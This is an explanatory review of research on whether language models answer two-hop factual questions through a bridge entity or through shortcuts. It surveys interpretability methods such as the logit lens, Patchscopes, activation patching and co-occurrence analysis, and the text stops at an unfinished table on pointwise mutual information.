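# What makes a language model take a shortcut or work step by step on a given query

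## Two routes to the same answer, and how to tell which one a model used

A two-hop query is a question whose answer combines two facts, such as "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Johansson was born in 1984 and Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, so the answer is the United States. Large language models can often answer such questions without writing out any intermediate steps, which researchers call latent reasoning. In chain of thought, the model first writes an intermediate step, such as "1984", and then names the country.

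Latent reasoning is the harder of the two to study because the network can reach a correct answer in more than one way, and the answer doesn't show which one it used.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the Johansson question as its running example, phrased as an unfinished sentence so that any model can complete it. Slightly reordered, the sentence is "The country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is". The head entity (e1) is Scarlett Johansson, who is named in the query. The bridge entity (e2) is 1984, which links the two facts and does not appear in the query. The answer entity (e3) is the United States. If r1 stands for "birth year of" and r2 for "host country of the Summer Olympics in", then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so the answer to the query is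 r2(r1(e1)).

On the stepwise route, which some papers call compositional, the network forms some internal representation of 1984 and uses it to reach the United States. On the shortcut route, which some papers call direct or idiomatic, the network reaches the United States without using 1984. It can do that in two ways. A subject-object shortcut gives an answer that often appears with the head entity. Johansson is American, and text about her often mentions the United States. A relation-object shortcut gives an answer that is common for that kind of question, whatever the head entity. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics four times, more than any other country, so it's a decent guess even without Johansson's name.

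All of these computations give the same answer, the United States, so the Johansson question is a bad test item. SOCRATES, the dataset from Yang and colleagues, leaves out cases like this one, where the answer is also the head entity's country of birth. The same question works better for the singer Rihanna, who was born in 1988 and comes from Barbados. Seoul hosted the 1988 Games, so the stepwise route gives South Korea, a subject-object shortcut would probably give Barbados, and a relation-object shortcut still gives the United States. A wrong answer about Rihanna can therefore help show which shortcut the model took.

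### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. The vectors pass through a series of layers, 32 in LLaMA 2 7B and 80 in LLaMA 3 70B. Each layer adds the result of its computation to each vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is a hidden state. Within each layer, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

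Two positions matter most for the stepwise route. By "born", the model has read the whole description of the year, so it can work out 1984 there. At the final "is", it has to produce the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six models for this pattern, using queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge (John Lennon) first became readable at the end of the first-hop description, at layer 7.7 on average. The answer (Yoko Ono) first became readable at the last token, at layer 16.9 on average. In between, attention carried information from the first position to the second.

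The order matters because the network runs through its layers once per token, from bottom to top, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose the weights that link 1984 to an American host are in layers 10 to 20. Those layers can use 1984 if the network has worked it out by layer 8, but not if it only does so at layer 25, because they have already run. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the written "1984" goes back into the first layer as input. A shortcut doesn't need 1984, so the network can go from Johansson to the United States in whichever layers hold that association.

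### Excluding guessable queries

The easiest way to detect a route is to remove the part of the query that a stepwise computation would need and check whether the model still answers correctly, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Yang and colleagues replace the name with "the person", and in another version delete the description of the year. If the model still answers "the United States", they discard the query, because a relation-object shortcut could have produced the answer. Biran and colleagues also delete the first relation and keep the name, which yields prompts such as "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that completes this with Yoko Ono probably has a direct link from the song to her. Their filter removed about 10% to 14% of the 82,020 starting queries, depending on the model.

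Yang and colleagues also discard outputs where the model lists several candidate answers, and outputs where it writes out the bridge, as in "1984, United States".

This filter cleans up a test set, but it's a much weaker guide to what happened on any one query. A model might guess the United States from the stripped prompt and still work through the year 1984 when it has the name, so the filter discards some stepwise cases along with the shortcuts. It can also miss shortcuts. It keeps a query if the shortcut alone doesn't rank the right answer first, but a shortcut that only lifts the answer from fifth place to second can still help decide the full query. Stripped prompts are also sometimes barely English. Deleting the relation from the Johansson query leaves the Olympics taking place "in Scarlett Johansson", and it's unclear what a model's response to that would prove.

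### Reading the bridge out of a hidden state

A more direct approach is to look for 1984 inside the network. A common tool is the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from a middle layer as if it came from the final layer. If h is the hidden state and W_U the unembedding matrix, the lens computes softmax(W_U h), which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers then check where "1984" ranks by probability. Reciprocal rank is one divided by that position, so it is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.1 for tenth, and close to zero for tokens ranked far down.

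*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measures how visible the bridge is by taking its highest reciprocal rank across all layers and all token positions in the query. The paper applies this measure to correctly answered examples from a range of two-hop tasks. With Llama 3 3B, 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most can be classed simply as showing the bridge or not. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym showed up clearly before the Spanish word did. The director almost never showed up when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, even though the model answered correctly.

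The blank reading doesn't establish that the model composed in the antonym task but took a shortcut in the film task, though that may well be true. The lens only works if middle layers encode things the same way as the top layer, and they need not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the lens on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. At the place where the text states the fact's object, the lens ranked that object in the top ten for 78% of the facts. At the bridge, it did so for at most 0.1% across layers 8 to 26.

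The same paper found a usable signal at the bridge with a different comparison. In models trained to replace an old fact with a new one, it measured whether the hidden state at the bridge was closer to the original model's state for the new entity or for the old one. Across three training methods, the models answered 36–45% of two-hop questions when the hidden state was closer to the new entity's in most of the layers examined, and 14–24% otherwise. So bridge information can matter to the answer in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

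The lens also poses a practical problem because it handles only one token at a time. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore use the first token of each entity's name to stand for the whole name, and drop examples where two entities share a first token. If a tokenizer splits 1984 into "198" and "4", they would have to search for "198", which also matches other years in the 1980s. Similarly, "United" matches both the United Kingdom and the United States.

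Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Patchscopes*, lets the model put a hidden state into words. For the Johansson query it would go like this:

1. Run the query and save the hidden state at "born" from some layer.
2. Start the model on an unrelated prompt, for instance a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder "x".
3. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one.
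4. Let the model carry on writing, and check whether it names 1984.

Biran and colleagues patched each saved state into every layer of the second run, sampled three continuations per patch, and counted a hit if any of them named the bridge. By this generous criterion, the bridge was readable at the end of the first hop in 41–78% of cases across their models, including queries the models went on to answer wrongly. Patchscopes also detected bridges in early layers where they were not yet among the lens's top tokens.

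Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn, however, that the second run's computation after the patch can add information the hidden state never held. Suppose the state at "born" encodes Scarlett Johansson and nothing about a year. The second run uses all the model's weights, so it could still write that she is an American actress born in 1984. The bridge, 1984, would then appear in the reading even though it never appeared in the original computation.

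Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave Llama 3 only the input text, with no access to any hidden state, and tested it on six fact-extraction tasks of the kind used to validate these methods. It averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. A good score on such tasks therefore doesn't show that the reading model got its answer from the hidden state. In tests where the reading model had facts that the inspected model lacked, the readings often followed the reading model's knowledge.

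Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Layer-Order Inversion* that Patchscopes output from the lowest layers is noisy enough to match an entity by accident, so they filter it. They also found that on queries with three or four hops, the final answer sometimes becomes readable at an earlier layer than the bridge, though they saw no such inversion on two-hop queries. Still, the layer at which something becomes readable is only loose evidence for when the network computed it.

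Even a perfect reading of a hidden state wouldn't show whether the network used the information there. A model may recall Johansson's birth year along with her films and nationality even when the query doesn't need the year. *Relation Before Entity* (2026), a study of how models recall single facts, distinguishes between information being available in a hidden state and that information controlling the output. Reviews of the field sometimes blur this distinction. In their survey *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) say a Patchscopes experiment showed that shortcut-prone queries bypass the bridge entirely. The experiment Yang and colleagues describe compared queries whose bridge is a country with queries whose bridge is a year, and found the bridge readable more often for countries. That is a difference in how often the bridge forms, but the experiment didn't compare shortcut-prone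 queries with other queries.

### Swapping the bridge

Testing whether a model uses an internal activation requires intervening on it. In activation patching, researchers replace the activation with one from another run and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching, which can give different results for the same activation. Copying an activation from an altered prompt's run into the original run shows whether the original activation was necessary, since the answer should break if it was. Copying the original activation into the altered run shows whether it was sufficient to restore the original answer.

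A natural test for the Johansson query is to run the Rihanna query, save the hidden state at "born" from a middle layer, and write it over the same position in the Johansson run. If the output changes to South Korea, the network was using the year. If it stays at the United States, the year probably didn't matter, or the patch came too late, after attention had already moved 1984 to later positions. An output of Barbados is harder to interpret, because a hidden state holds everything the network has put at that position, so a patch meant to transfer the year can also transfer nationality.

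Khandelwal and Pavlick ran an experiment of this sort, using two tasks that share a first hop. They took a hidden state from a run that was translating one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that was translating another word's antonym into Spanish. On their measure of effect, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the Spanish for the first word's antonym rose by 0.20. The German task did not require that Spanish word, so the patch must have contained the antonym itself, which the second run then translated. This is strong evidence for the stepwise route. But the German for the first word's antonym also rose, by 0.24, which means the patch contained more than the antonym.

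The effects were smaller for the tasks that lead from a product to its company's headquarters or chief executive. In these tasks, they were larger in examples where the logit lens had shown a bridge than in those where it hadn't. This is some evidence that the lens tracks something real, at least on these tasks.

### What share of an answer depends on the bridge

Patching can also measure the size of an effect, usually by the logit difference, which is the answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen alternative. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this metric, partly because it can detect components that push the model away from the right answer.

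Take some invented figures for the Johansson query, with South Korea as the rival. In the intact run, the United States leads by 6.0. With the bridge removed, the lead falls to 2.0. Then

share = (6.0 − 2.0) / 6.0 = 4.0 / 6.0 ≈ 0.67

and two thirds of the lead depends on the bridge. The remaining third comes from elsewhere, presumably from shortcuts. This is a mix within one prediction. It is a different quantity from the share of queries a model handles stepwise, though people use "mix" for both.

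The model would still answer "the United States" after the removal, so checking only the answer would show no effect, and measuring probabilities would show a small one. If these two countries were the only options, reducing the logit lead from 6.0 to 2.0 would lower the probability of "the United States" from about 99.8% to 88%, which makes the contribution look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits for roughly this reason, since the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

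*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same formula to compute shares from real measurements, on a simpler task where models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, intervening on a single neuron cut the margin from 7.78 to 3.67, a share of 52.7%. The intervention replaced the neuron's signal with the signal from the opposite statement instead of removing it, which can change the share. If 1984 adds 4.0 to a lead of 6.0 over South Korea, replacing it with something neutral leaves 2.0. Replacing it with 1988 might subtract another 4.0, for a lead of −2.0 and a "share" of 133%. A share can therefore be interpreted only if "removed" is defined.

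The calculation also assumes that contributions add, so that the 6.0 is 4.0 from the bridge plus 2.0 from everything else, and removing the 4.0 leaves the 2.0 unchanged. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are a nearly linear function of it (a final normalisation step keeps them from being exactly linear). Heimersheim and Nanda report that most patching effects are additive in logits.

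The formula becomes inaccurate when other components compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer during factual recall makes another layer partly compensate by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across the whole range of pretraining text, though it was imperfect and noisy. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 of the original contribution. In the invented example, the bridge contributes 4.0, so removing it would cause other components to supply an extra 2.8, and the lead would drop only from 6.0 to 4.8. The formula would then give the bridge a share of 20% instead of the true 67%. With two-hop queries, the backup could easily be the shortcut itself, a link from Johansson to the United States that adds little while 1984 is present and much more once it is removed.

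Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups switch on. In their account, some components always push against the answer in proportion to the strength of the main signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 68 fit this linear relationship, and most of those pushed against the signal. If they are right, the small measured drop is the bridge's true *net* effect, because the opposition was already there, but if backups do switch on, the drop understates the bridge's contribution.

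One check is to remove the bridge alone, the shortcut alone, and then both. If their contributions add, the two separate drops in performance sum to the drop from removing both. If either route is enough alone, each separate removal lowers performance only a little, and removing both eliminates nearly all of it. Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder version of this in models where two neurons carried the signal. Slightly weakening both neurons changed the other components by more than the two separate effects combined. For two-hop queries, the check assumes that one can remove the shortcut without affecting the stepwise route, which is open to dispute.

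### Accuracy is not the route

Most of the literature measures accuracy on two-hop queries, which is easier to measure than the route a model used. Latent composability is the share of two-hop queries a model answers correctly without written steps, counting only queries whose two single facts it knows. The compositionality gap is the share of those same queries it gets wrong. Neither figure identifies the route, because both routes can produce right or wrong answers.

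Both routes succeed on the Johansson query because everything in it leads to the United States. Shortcuts fail whenever the popular answer is wrong, as it would be for Rihanna. The stepwise route can fail halfway. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly every individual fact but answered only 11 to 14 of the combined questions correctly, depending on the model and the phrasing. Their typical mistake was to find the bridge and give it as the answer without completing the second step, such as answering "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on the inner workings of these models, where the network retrieves the right bridge but its higher layers often don't use it.

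Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, across tasks in Llama 3 3B, the visibility of the bridge accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). In four other models the figure ranged from 8% to 45%. They also found the bridge plainly visible in many queries that the model got wrong. So when some property of a query raises accuracy, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model used the stepwise route more often, the route became more reliable where the model already used it, or the shortcuts improved.

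There are several competing explanations for which route a model takes on a given query. The route may depend on whether the head and answer entities appear together in training text often enough to form a direct link, or on how common each entity is by itself. It may depend on how much training the model has had with the bridge entity. The geometry of the model's representations may let it get from head to answer in one step, or the bridge may form too late for the layers that need it. The route may also depend on the model's size and how much computation it gets. Johansson is famous, American and the subject of a great deal of text, so several of these explanations predict the same route for her.

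## The case that co-occurrence of head and answer decides

Language models learn by predicting the next token of their training text, which rewards a correct prediction whichever route produced it. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in thousands of documents, a model can lower its prediction error on many of them by making the country more likely whenever the name is present. This link also makes "United States" a more likely answer to the Olympics question. Because the link leaves less error for later training to correct, there is less pressure on the model to develop a stepwise route for such pairs.

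If this is right, the route depends mainly on co-occurrence, the number of training documents or passages that contain both the head and the answer. A high count would produce a shortcut, and if the count were zero, the model would have to go through the bridge or fail. There is a precedent in research on single facts. Yang and colleagues note that frequent co-occurrence can make models prefer a common word to the correct answer.

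### Counting pairs and comparing neurons

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the first direct test in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*. They took 3,000 chains of facts, a thousand each of two, three and four hops, from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. For example, the chain for a question about the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO runs from Twitter through Jack Dorsey to the United States. They then counted how often the first and last entities of each chain appear together in Wikipedia and in a 10-billion-token sample of Dolma, a public training corpus.

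More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once, some over 10,000 times. Twitter and the United States appeared together 35,435 times in Wikipedia. Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump, the head and answer of a question about Rivers's head of state, never appeared together. The two corpora gave similar results (a correlation of 0.74), so the researchers used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data.

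These counts are rough. Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer is based, supposedly appear together 25,834 times in Wikipedia. That seems far too many for a soft drink, and the search may have inflated the count by also matching "Fantasy".

The Wikipedia snapshot also dates from November 2023, two years after the release of GPT-J, one of the two models in the study.

To see whether the counts matter inside the model, Ju and colleagues used a method called knowledge neurons, which scores each MLP neuron by its effect on the probability of the correct answer. They raise the neuron from zero to its normal value w̄ in m = 20 steps, measure at each step how fast the probability P changes, and combine the slopes:

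Attr(w) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P/∂w, summed over the steps k = 1 to m, with the neuron at (k/m)w̄

They keep the neurons that score above a threshold v, normally 0.2. If N_multi is the set for the multi-hop question and N_single the set for its separate single-hop questions, the overlap is

O = |N_single ∩ N_multi| / |N_single|

A model that answers the Twitter question step by step should reuse neurons that help it name Twitter's CEO and Dorsey's citizenship. A low overlap suggests that it reached the answer another way. The table gives the overlap in GPT-J, in percent. The few-shot prompts show two solved examples and ask for the answer directly.

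| Prompt | Times pair seen together | v = 0.1 | v = 0.2 | v = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 10 or fewer | 3.09 | 3.41 | 7.67 |
| Few-shot | more than 10 | 2.40 | 2.89 | 6.76 |
| Chain of thought | 10 or fewer | 3.01 | 3.61 | 8.08 |
| Chain of thought | more than 10 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 7.82 |

The overlap is lower for frequent pairs in every comparison, as expected if those pairs have stronger shortcuts. The difference also shrinks when the model writes out its steps. But at the main threshold, the difference is only half a percentage point with few-shot prompts and 0.15 points with chain of thought, and the table has no margins of error.

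The formula makes all these values small. N_single is about ten times as large as N_multi because it pools neurons from two to four questions, so the overlap would be only about 10% even if the model reused every multi-hop neuron. Chain length can also affect the overlap, since a four-hop chain pools more single-hop questions than a two-hop chain. If the frequent pairs include more long chains, their overlap could be lower without any shortcut.

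The neurons may also store patterns of word use instead of knowledge, a criticism that Ju and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the neurons would still reveal how the model reaches its answer, but the small effect makes this harder to accept. The Twitter question and the question about Dorsey's citizenship have the same answer, so any neuron that only promotes the words "United States" can count as shared reasoning.

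*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) applies the method to each fact separately. It labels a correct two-hop answer a shortcut if the neurons for either fact are much less active than when the model answers the single-hop question. This classifies individual queries, but it assumes that a model recalls a fact through the same neurons in single-hop and two-hop questions.

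### Answers that survive an edit

Another test is to edit a fact. If GPT-J links Twitter directly to the United States, changing Dorsey's citizenship to Latvia shouldn't change its answer to the Twitter question. Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods (MEND, ROME and MEMIT) to GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, then asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. They counted a shortcut failure when the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly after the edit but still gave the old multi-hop answer.

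Between 14.6% and 24.1% of cases had at least one such failure, depending on the model and the editor. The paper bases its statement that shortcuts cause roughly 20% of failures on these percentages, although they are shares of all edited cases, not of failures. Cases that failed in all three wordings had higher co-occurrence counts.

A shortcut would produce the old answer, but so would a stepwise computation that uses an unedited copy of the fact. ROME changes one early layer, the fifth in GPT-J and the sixth in LLaMA-2. If the model computes that the CEO is Dorsey only at layer 8, the edited layer has already run, and later layers may still link Dorsey to the United States. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes writing the same fact into several layers. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall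 under Knowledge Editing* (2024) likewise found that edits based on single-hop prompts don't adequately change the deeper layers that later hops rely on. This can't be the whole explanation, because MEND edits the last three layers and had similar failure rates.

Some old answers may also be guesses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports that an unedited model still gave the original answer to 7.9% of questions after the researchers swapped the head entity for one with a different bridge.

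The results for frequent pairs do not fit the shortcut explanation well. In all six combinations of model and editor, shortcut failures were more common among pairs with a count above 10 than in the full dataset, but so were cases with at least one correct updated answer. With ROME on LLaMA-2, shortcut failures rose from 24.1% to 32.1%, and cases with a correct updated answer rose from 12.2% to 17.7%. If a direct link had replaced the stepwise route for these pairs, correct updated answers should have been rarer. Perhaps the models have learned these chains better and so give fewer unrelated wrong answers.

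Ju and colleagues also set the neurons behind the old multi-hop answers to zero. This reduced shortcut failures from 32.1% to 25.4% when LLaMA-2 was edited with ROME, but barely changed them when GPT-J was edited with MEND (25.8% to 25.4%). The method selects these neurons because they raise the probability of the old answer, so zeroing them could suppress that answer whether the model takes a shortcut or works step by step.

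In a more informative experiment, Yao, Fang and colleagues (*CaKE*, 2025) selected queries that LLaMA 3 8B Instruct answers correctly even without the first relation, which is the usual sign of a shortcut. For a query about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, this means removing the words about the country. They then edited the first fact to give the head a new bridge. The model gave the answer that follows from the new bridge in about 65% of cases.

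So the model could use the bridge on most of these queries, even though they were thought to invite shortcuts. Yao and colleagues suggest that it sometimes fills in the missing relation, getting from the Eiffel Tower to France without being asked for a country. The experiment doesn't establish that the model used the bridge before the edit, since an edit might make the new bridge unusually strong. The other 35% could be shortcuts or edits that failed to carry over. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong association between head and answer makes the bridge irrelevant.

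GPT-J, from 2021, and LLaMA-2, from 2023, are far weaker than current models. Liu and colleagues found signs that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder queries, so the results from 2024 may overstate how much today's models depend on it.

### Removing the pairs

Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach with SOCRATES, removing queries whose head and answer appear together and measuring how well models do on the rest. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find well-known facts that people rarely combine, such as the year a university opened and that year's Nobel laureate in literature. They dropped queries where the head's name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" reveals the United States. This left about 100,000 candidates.

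Most companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers used six public corpora, with about 4.8 billion unique documents, as a proxy. They removed a query if any name for the head and any name for the answer appeared together in at least one document, which left about 32,000 queries. After they ran further checks and kept fewer of the queries with a year as the bridge, the final dataset had 7,232.

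The filter changes the mix of questions. Of the 7,232 queries left, 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, and models do much better with countries. For a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues built a shortcut-prone dataset with almost the same mix of relations but no filtering. Latent composability was about three times lower on SOCRATES than on this unfiltered dataset.

That gap combines two changes, because the shortcut-prone condition also skipped the filters for guessable queries and written-out steps. The filter for guessable queries removes a query only when the model answered the full version correctly, so it can only lower the score. If a model answers 12 of 100 queries correctly and 6 of those are guessable, the filter lowers its score from 12% to 6 out of 94, or 6.4%, although the model hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues attribute the threefold drop to the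 removal of direct shortcuts and call much of the apparent reasoning ability "illusory", which is more than this comparison can support.

Yang and colleagues also checked Compositional Celebrities, an earlier dataset whose creators had tried to write questions unlikely to appear in training data. The head and answer appeared together in at least one Dolma document for 7,415 of its 8,693 queries (85.3%). The share was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, but 20.5% for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

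One shared document is a sensible limit for a dataset meant to exclude shortcuts, but it is weak evidence of how many answers come from them. The share was also 100% for questions about a country's rounded latitude. A number like 38 can appear in a document about almost anyone, and models are unlikely to learn a useful link from that.

When researchers control all the training facts, they can calculate how much of a model's accuracy direct links between head and answer could explain. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) does this for questions drawn from a knowledge graph. The head and answer appeared together in a single-hop fact for 528 of 6,133 held-out two-hop questions, so direct links could account for at most 8.6% accuracy.

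### Correct answers without co-occurrence

OLMo 7B allows a stricter test because its developers released its training data in order, along with checkpoints saved during training. Yang and colleagues searched every training sequence, kept only queries whose head and answer never appeared together, and tested 557 checkpoints. In 110 cases, the model had learned both single facts at some point and its answers never looked like guesses. It answered 13 of these two-hop queries correctly at some point, 12 of them only after learning both facts.

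One of these queries asks for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located. OLMo first learned that the university is in the Philippines and that the country's anthem is "Lupang Hinirang", and later began to answer the combined question. We would expect this order if the model worked step by step, and direct co-occurrence can't explain the answer.

So co-occurrence isn't necessary for a correct answer, but OLMo still failed in 97 of the 110 cases. Models may rarely succeed without a direct link, or OLMo 7B may have been bad at two-hop queries generally. A matching analysis of pairs that do appear together would help to tell which. The model also may not have used the bridge in the 13 successes. The university and the anthem both appear with "Philippines", so training could have brought their representations close together even though they never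 shared a sequence.

For models with private training data, Yang and colleagues also used Google Search to check queries whose bridge is a country. Removing head-answer pairs that appeared together in search results lowered composability by a relative average of only 3% across the five models with enough queries left to measure. Success on these queries therefore doesn't seem to come from pairs that the proxy corpus missed.

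### How co-occurrence could raise accuracy

The filtering experiments are decent evidence that co-occurrence goes with higher accuracy, but the extra correct answers needn't be shortcuts. Suppose a model answers 9 of 100 queries correctly when head and answer appear together and 3 of 100 when they don't. The model may still have used the bridge for some of the 6 extra answers, with a direct link from head to answer adding just enough to make them correct.

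Co-occurrence can also strengthen the stepwise route. Yang and colleagues illustrate the Johansson shortcut with a list of events in the United States in 1984 that includes both her birth and the Los Angeles Games. A model trained on that list could learn to link Johansson to the United States, but it would also get more training on her birth year and on the host of the 1984 Games. That could raise composability, because a model that can state a fact when asked directly may still not recall it reliably within a longer question. Famous entities also appear together more often by chance, so co-occurrence is hard to separate from entity frequency.

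### Connecting the counts to the model's internals

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide the closest existing link between counts and internal computation in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied single-hop relations, such as the one from a country to its largest city, and asked when a simple linear formula can replace the model's own computation. The formula is o ≈ Ws + b, where s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, o is the final hidden state that produces the object, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. They tested the formula by using it to edit a subject's hidden state and checking whether the model then named a different, chosen object.

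The success rate of these edits correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence of subject and object (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). The edits worked almost perfectly once the average co-occurrence count passed roughly 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. This held even early in training.

A two-hop shortcut could work the same way if the model treats "host of the Olympics in the birth year of" as one relation. Frequent pairs would then produce a simple map from head to answer, which is a plausible mechanism for the co-occurrence view. But the study can't show that such a map replaces a stepwise computation, because it tests single-hop relations, which have no intermediate entity to skip. It also compares averages for whole relations, so it doesn't show what happens on a given query.

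*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examines two-hop questions and reports a direct dependency between the subject and the answer in models that answer correctly. This supports the idea that direct links exist. However, the answer also depends on the subject when a model works step by step, so the decisive test is whether the dependency remains when the bridge is held fixed. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) control the pretraining data, but their main findings concern which questions the models can answer.

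No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared head-answer co-occurrence counts with a measure of the model's route (shortcut or step by step) on the same two-hop queries. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how visible the bridge is in models including OLMo 2, but did not count co-occurrences. Merullo and colleagues have released a tool for counting them in training data. Researchers could group queries by co-occurrence, match the groups on entity frequency and on how well the model knows each single fact, and then swap the bridge inside the network. If co-occurrence decides the route, the swap should change the answer less as the count rises.

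## The case for entity frequency

Scarlett Johansson and the United States would appear together in many documents even if Johansson had no connection with the country, because both names are common. Some of the apparent effect of co-occurrence may therefore come from entity frequency, the number of times an entity appears in the training data. But a two-hop query involves three entities, and their frequencies may have opposite effects.

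### Head, bridge and answer

The more often a head entity appears in training data, the more direct associations it has. For example, a model trained on thousands of articles about Johansson has had many chances to link the name to a country, which favours the shortcut. But it has also had more chances to learn the birth year, which makes the first hop easier. Head frequency therefore favours the shortcut only if the direct links strengthen faster than the fact needed for the first hop.

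A frequent bridge should make both hops easier, because it is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second. There is good evidence that models recall single facts better on common topics. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, some with millions of published works and others with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

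quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training), and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

A frequent bridge entity may also be easier for later layers to use. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) recovered the full names of frequent entities, but not less common ones, from a single hidden state in the middle layers. Still, a model that finds each hop easy may not be able to combine them. Karmim and colleagues trained small models that correctly answered 97% of single-hop questions about a group of invented people but only about 1% of two-hop questions about them.

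A model can more easily guess a frequent answer from the type of question alone. The filter for guessable queries targets this relation-object shortcut.

These effects can conflict within one query. Suppose the Johansson question instead named an obscure baseball player born in 1984. The model has few direct links from the player's name to anything, which favours the stepwise route. But the United States is as easy to guess as before, which favours the shortcut.

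Most work on popularity measures only accuracy, which can't separate these effects. *CoLoTa* (2025) compares commonsense questions about popular entities with counterparts about rare ones. Models' question-answering accuracy was 0.15 to 0.27 lower for the rare entities, and they made more reasoning errors and more factual errors. *CommonWhy* (2026) found a similar decline with the reasoning patterns held fixed. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 0.354 for the least popular entities to 0.472 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed near 0.09.

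All three measure an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements, which is a poor substitute for counting its mentions in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared Wikidata counts with counts in Dolma and found a correlation of only 0.29 on a log scale.

### What two common names share by chance

Suppose a corpus has N documents, of which n₁ contain the head and n₃ contain the answer. If the two are unrelated, the head should appear in the same fraction of the answer's documents as of all documents, which is n₁/N. The expected number of shared documents is therefore

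n₁ × n₃ / N

In a corpus of a billion documents, if 100,000 contain the head and 10 million contain the answer, the two would appear together in about 100,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 documents even with no real association. That is far above the threshold of 10 that Ju and colleagues used to separate frequent pairs from the rest, although they counted in a much smaller corpus.

Chance co-occurrences like these shouldn't create a shortcut. The answer appears in 1% of all documents and in 1% of documents that mention the head entity, so the entity's name doesn't help the model predict the answer.

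The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) gives the formula as

pmi(x; y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] = log [p(x | y) / p(x)]

If n₁₃ is the number of shared documents, this becomes log [n₁₃ N / (n₁ n₃)], the logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. It is zero when the pair appears together as often as expected by chance, and positive when it appears together more often. The table gives some invented pairs in a corpus of a billion documents, using base-2 logarithms.

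| Documents with head | Documents with answer | Shared by chance | Actually shared | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
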